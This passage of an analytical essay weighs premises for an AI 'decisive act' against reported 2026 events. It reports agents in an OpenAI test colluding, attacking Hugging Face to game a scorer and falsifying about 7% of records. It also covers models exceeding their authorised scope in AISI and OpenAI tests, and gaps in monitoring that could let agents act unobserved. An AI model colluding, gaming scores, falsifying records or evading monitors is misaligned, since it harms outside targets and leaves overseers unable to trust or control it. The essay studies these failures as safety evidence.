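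A company that waits alone can therefore lose much of its lead while giving the world only a few extra days. If its rivals waited too, it would keep its lead and the world would gain more time. This explains why voluntary steps have been small, and why the companies taking them also ask for laws. It also shows that Anthropic does not behave like a developer planning a decisive act, since such a developer would try to keep every week of its lead.

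techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critic's blog post, doubts that the delay cost Anthropic anything. The company had its stock market debut on 19 November, and its products came out on schedule that autumn. Nobody outside saw the original training date, so nobody outside can check that it moved. But the post also points out that Anthropic had disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its October filing to investors, where a false statement carries legal risk, and concludes that the company probably did postpone something.

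In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz objects more broadly that Anthropic, by trying to stay near the front so that others will copy its safety practices, also encourages them to race. Amodei concedes that being ahead accelerates the whole field. If Anthropic's practices aren't good enough, as Mowshowitz believes, the harm from racing may outweigh the benefit of its example.

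### Which steps bind anyone

No company was legally required to make these pauses, and each could end its own when it chose. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September, is also voluntary, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). It calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord could still matter if auditors get real access, because a later law could build on their work.

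In September the American and Chinese governments agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, said it aimed to prevent misunderstandings, share good ways of testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control, and set up a direct channel for reporting serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. After Trump and Xi Jinping met in China in November, Bessent said they had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that this agreement appeared in no written statement.

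In MIRI's path to a treaty, the incident channel is part of the second stage, when the two governments would also notify each other of major training runs. Bessent's list does not include these notices, let alone limits on training. Trump has said that the United States opposes "anything to control or stifle" superintelligence. He called it "almost completely good" but added that people had to watch it and be careful.

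In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes a federal law that would require risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, impose a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and regulate the pace of the most advanced development. The government could block a company from training, releasing or internally using a model that posed an unacceptable risk to the public. At the start of December this was only a proposal. Some members of Congress want stricter measures. Representative Yassamin Ansari called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Lotz expects the coming shift of power in Washington to matter.

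On the same day as Amodei's essay, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. If every developer kept to such limits, nobody would build the kind of system that Yudkowsky thinks a decisive act requires. But they need much more agreement than an incident channel does, including from companies and countries that have promised nothing.

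Even people who want a slowdown disagree about how long it must last and how much international agreement it needs. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels would greatly reduce the risk, if companies used the time to work on alignment. He calls a full pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, and that the United States therefore can't do it alone. He would have the United States pause research as soon as possible to show China it is serious, and then negotiate. If China refused, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without falling behind.

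The response has been faster than Yudkowsky's account of human institutions would suggest. Within five months of the attack, the leading companies had endorsed a slower pace and two rival governments had begun to talk. But there was no binding limit on the pace of development, and METR found that research at Anthropic was still accelerating. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, it more than doubled between the attack and the start of December. Amodei fears a far more destructive attack within six to 12 months, which would give lawmakers until some time between March and September 2027 to act. The evidence from 2026 has not refuted the coordination premise, but it has made the premise look less certain.

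### What the agents did in July

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the fullest outside account of the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing the cyber skills of tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them apart. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over several days. About 700 joined the attack.

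Mistakes in the test had made many of the agents' tasks impossible. These agents looked for a way to get a passing score anyway, which led to the attack. It seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the scoring worked. The agents' recorded reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as outside their assigned tasks but joined it regardless. Some also risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group.

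For a decisive act, the agents' attempts to change the records of what they had done are as worrying as the attack. About 7% of the records the investigators examined contained small falsifications. The investigators saw no successful changes to the main records after the fact. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary of the same investigation, reports that the agents were mostly trying to fool an automatic scorer and only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. But someone deciding whether to stop an operation needs accurate records, whatever reason an AI has for changing them.

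The three investigators spent only six days at OpenAI, which chose the period and the questions they could study. They relied heavily on AI to read the records, although the AI was often unreliable. Assessing how well OpenAI's safeguards worked was not part of their assignment. An unreleased model that OpenAI calls "highly persistent" carried out most of the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5% of the activity. The attack may therefore reveal more about how OpenAI trained one model than about advanced AI in general.

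According to The Decoder, METR has called for independent researchers to investigate whether particular training runs reinforce misbehaviour and whether a developer's planned remedies would remove the causes. A full investigation could take weeks or months.

There is evidence that the problem extends beyond one model. Amodei writes that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that three Claude models broke into real organisations because of mistakes in the test setup. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). One of the July investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence,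 called the Hugging Face attack a major warning that might be the last.

### Whether stronger models obey better

AISI's pre-release tests of GPT-6 Astra seem to count against the control premise. With OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, the model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The attacks were all simulated, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

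AISI's figures count completed attacks, so the more than fourfold rise doesn't prove that Astra is less obedient. GPT-5.6 Sol may have attempted many attacks that it was too weak to finish. But even if Astra exceeds its orders no more often than Sol did, it is more dangerous because it succeeds more often.

OpenAI found a similar fault in its next model. It had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October, but shelved the release after internal tests showed that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The decision is evidence of restraint, since the company held back a product in a close race. The test results are evidence against the control premise, because OpenAI had not made the model obey reliably despite a strong commercial reason to do so and more than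 two months of warning since the attack.

OpenAI may have largely fixed the fault by the time it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, but AISI's hardest network test did not show whether that model would leave other systems alone when told to. Even good behaviour in tests would be weak evidence, because the agents in July spent days studying how their own test worked.

Systems that don't reliably keep to their orders therefore now have strong offensive ability. The safeguards companies have added since July may make ordinary use much safer, but many would hinder a decisive act. OpenAI cut its research models off from the internet, which an AI would need to disable rivals around the world. A company planning an attack would also have to switch off the limits on cyber requests in Astra's public version.

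Monitoring is one safeguard that could stay in place. OpenAI says that in its autumn tests it found no route to the internet that agents could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors. But The Straits Times reports that METR and Redwood Research had found a weakness in OpenAI's internal systems that could have let agents take hundreds of actions unmonitored. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, though METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

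### The strength premise and a more limited act

The events of 2026 give the strength premise some support. The models in the July attack were far too weak to stop every AI project, but they were no longer plainly safe. If systems stop being plainly safe long before they become strong enough, and greater strength doesn't restore safety, no system will ever be both safe and strong enough for a decisive act.

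This argument is weakest in its assumption about greater strength. Developers might find a training method that makes capable systems obedient, for instance by no longer rewarding persistence on impossible tasks. The faults of 2026 would then have come from a particular way of training AI. Amodei expects studying today's models to help, and calls them "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well. A year of faults at two leading companies makes an early solution less likely but doesn't rule one out.

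A developer might instead try something smaller, such as setting a single rival back by a few months. The system would need less ability for this, but it would still have to follow orders: attack only that rival, stop when told to and report accurately. In July the agents attacked a company unrelated to their task, and some tried to falsify their records.

AISI's figures allow a rough estimate of how hard it would be to keep a limited act within its orders. If the act took ten separate operations, each with a 29.2% chance of spreading to an unauthorised target, the chance that all ten would stay within their orders would be about 3%. At GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of 6.3%, it would be about 52%. For a 95% chance, the developer would need a rate of about 0.5% per operation. These numbers are only illustrative, because real operations would differ from AISI's simulation and from one another. But an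 unauthorised attack on a foreign government's network could start the conflict the developer had hoped to avoid by keeping the act small.

Using AI for limited tasks other than attacks is more promising. Weaker systems could look for flaws in software, watch other AI agents, or help inspectors check whether a data centre is keeping to an agreement. People could run the same check with several different systems and review the results before acting on them. An AI that exceeded its orders could still do damage, so these systems would need narrow access and good monitoring. If they made a ban on dangerous training easy to verify, that would cast serious doubt on the strength premise, but no government has yet agreed to such a ban.
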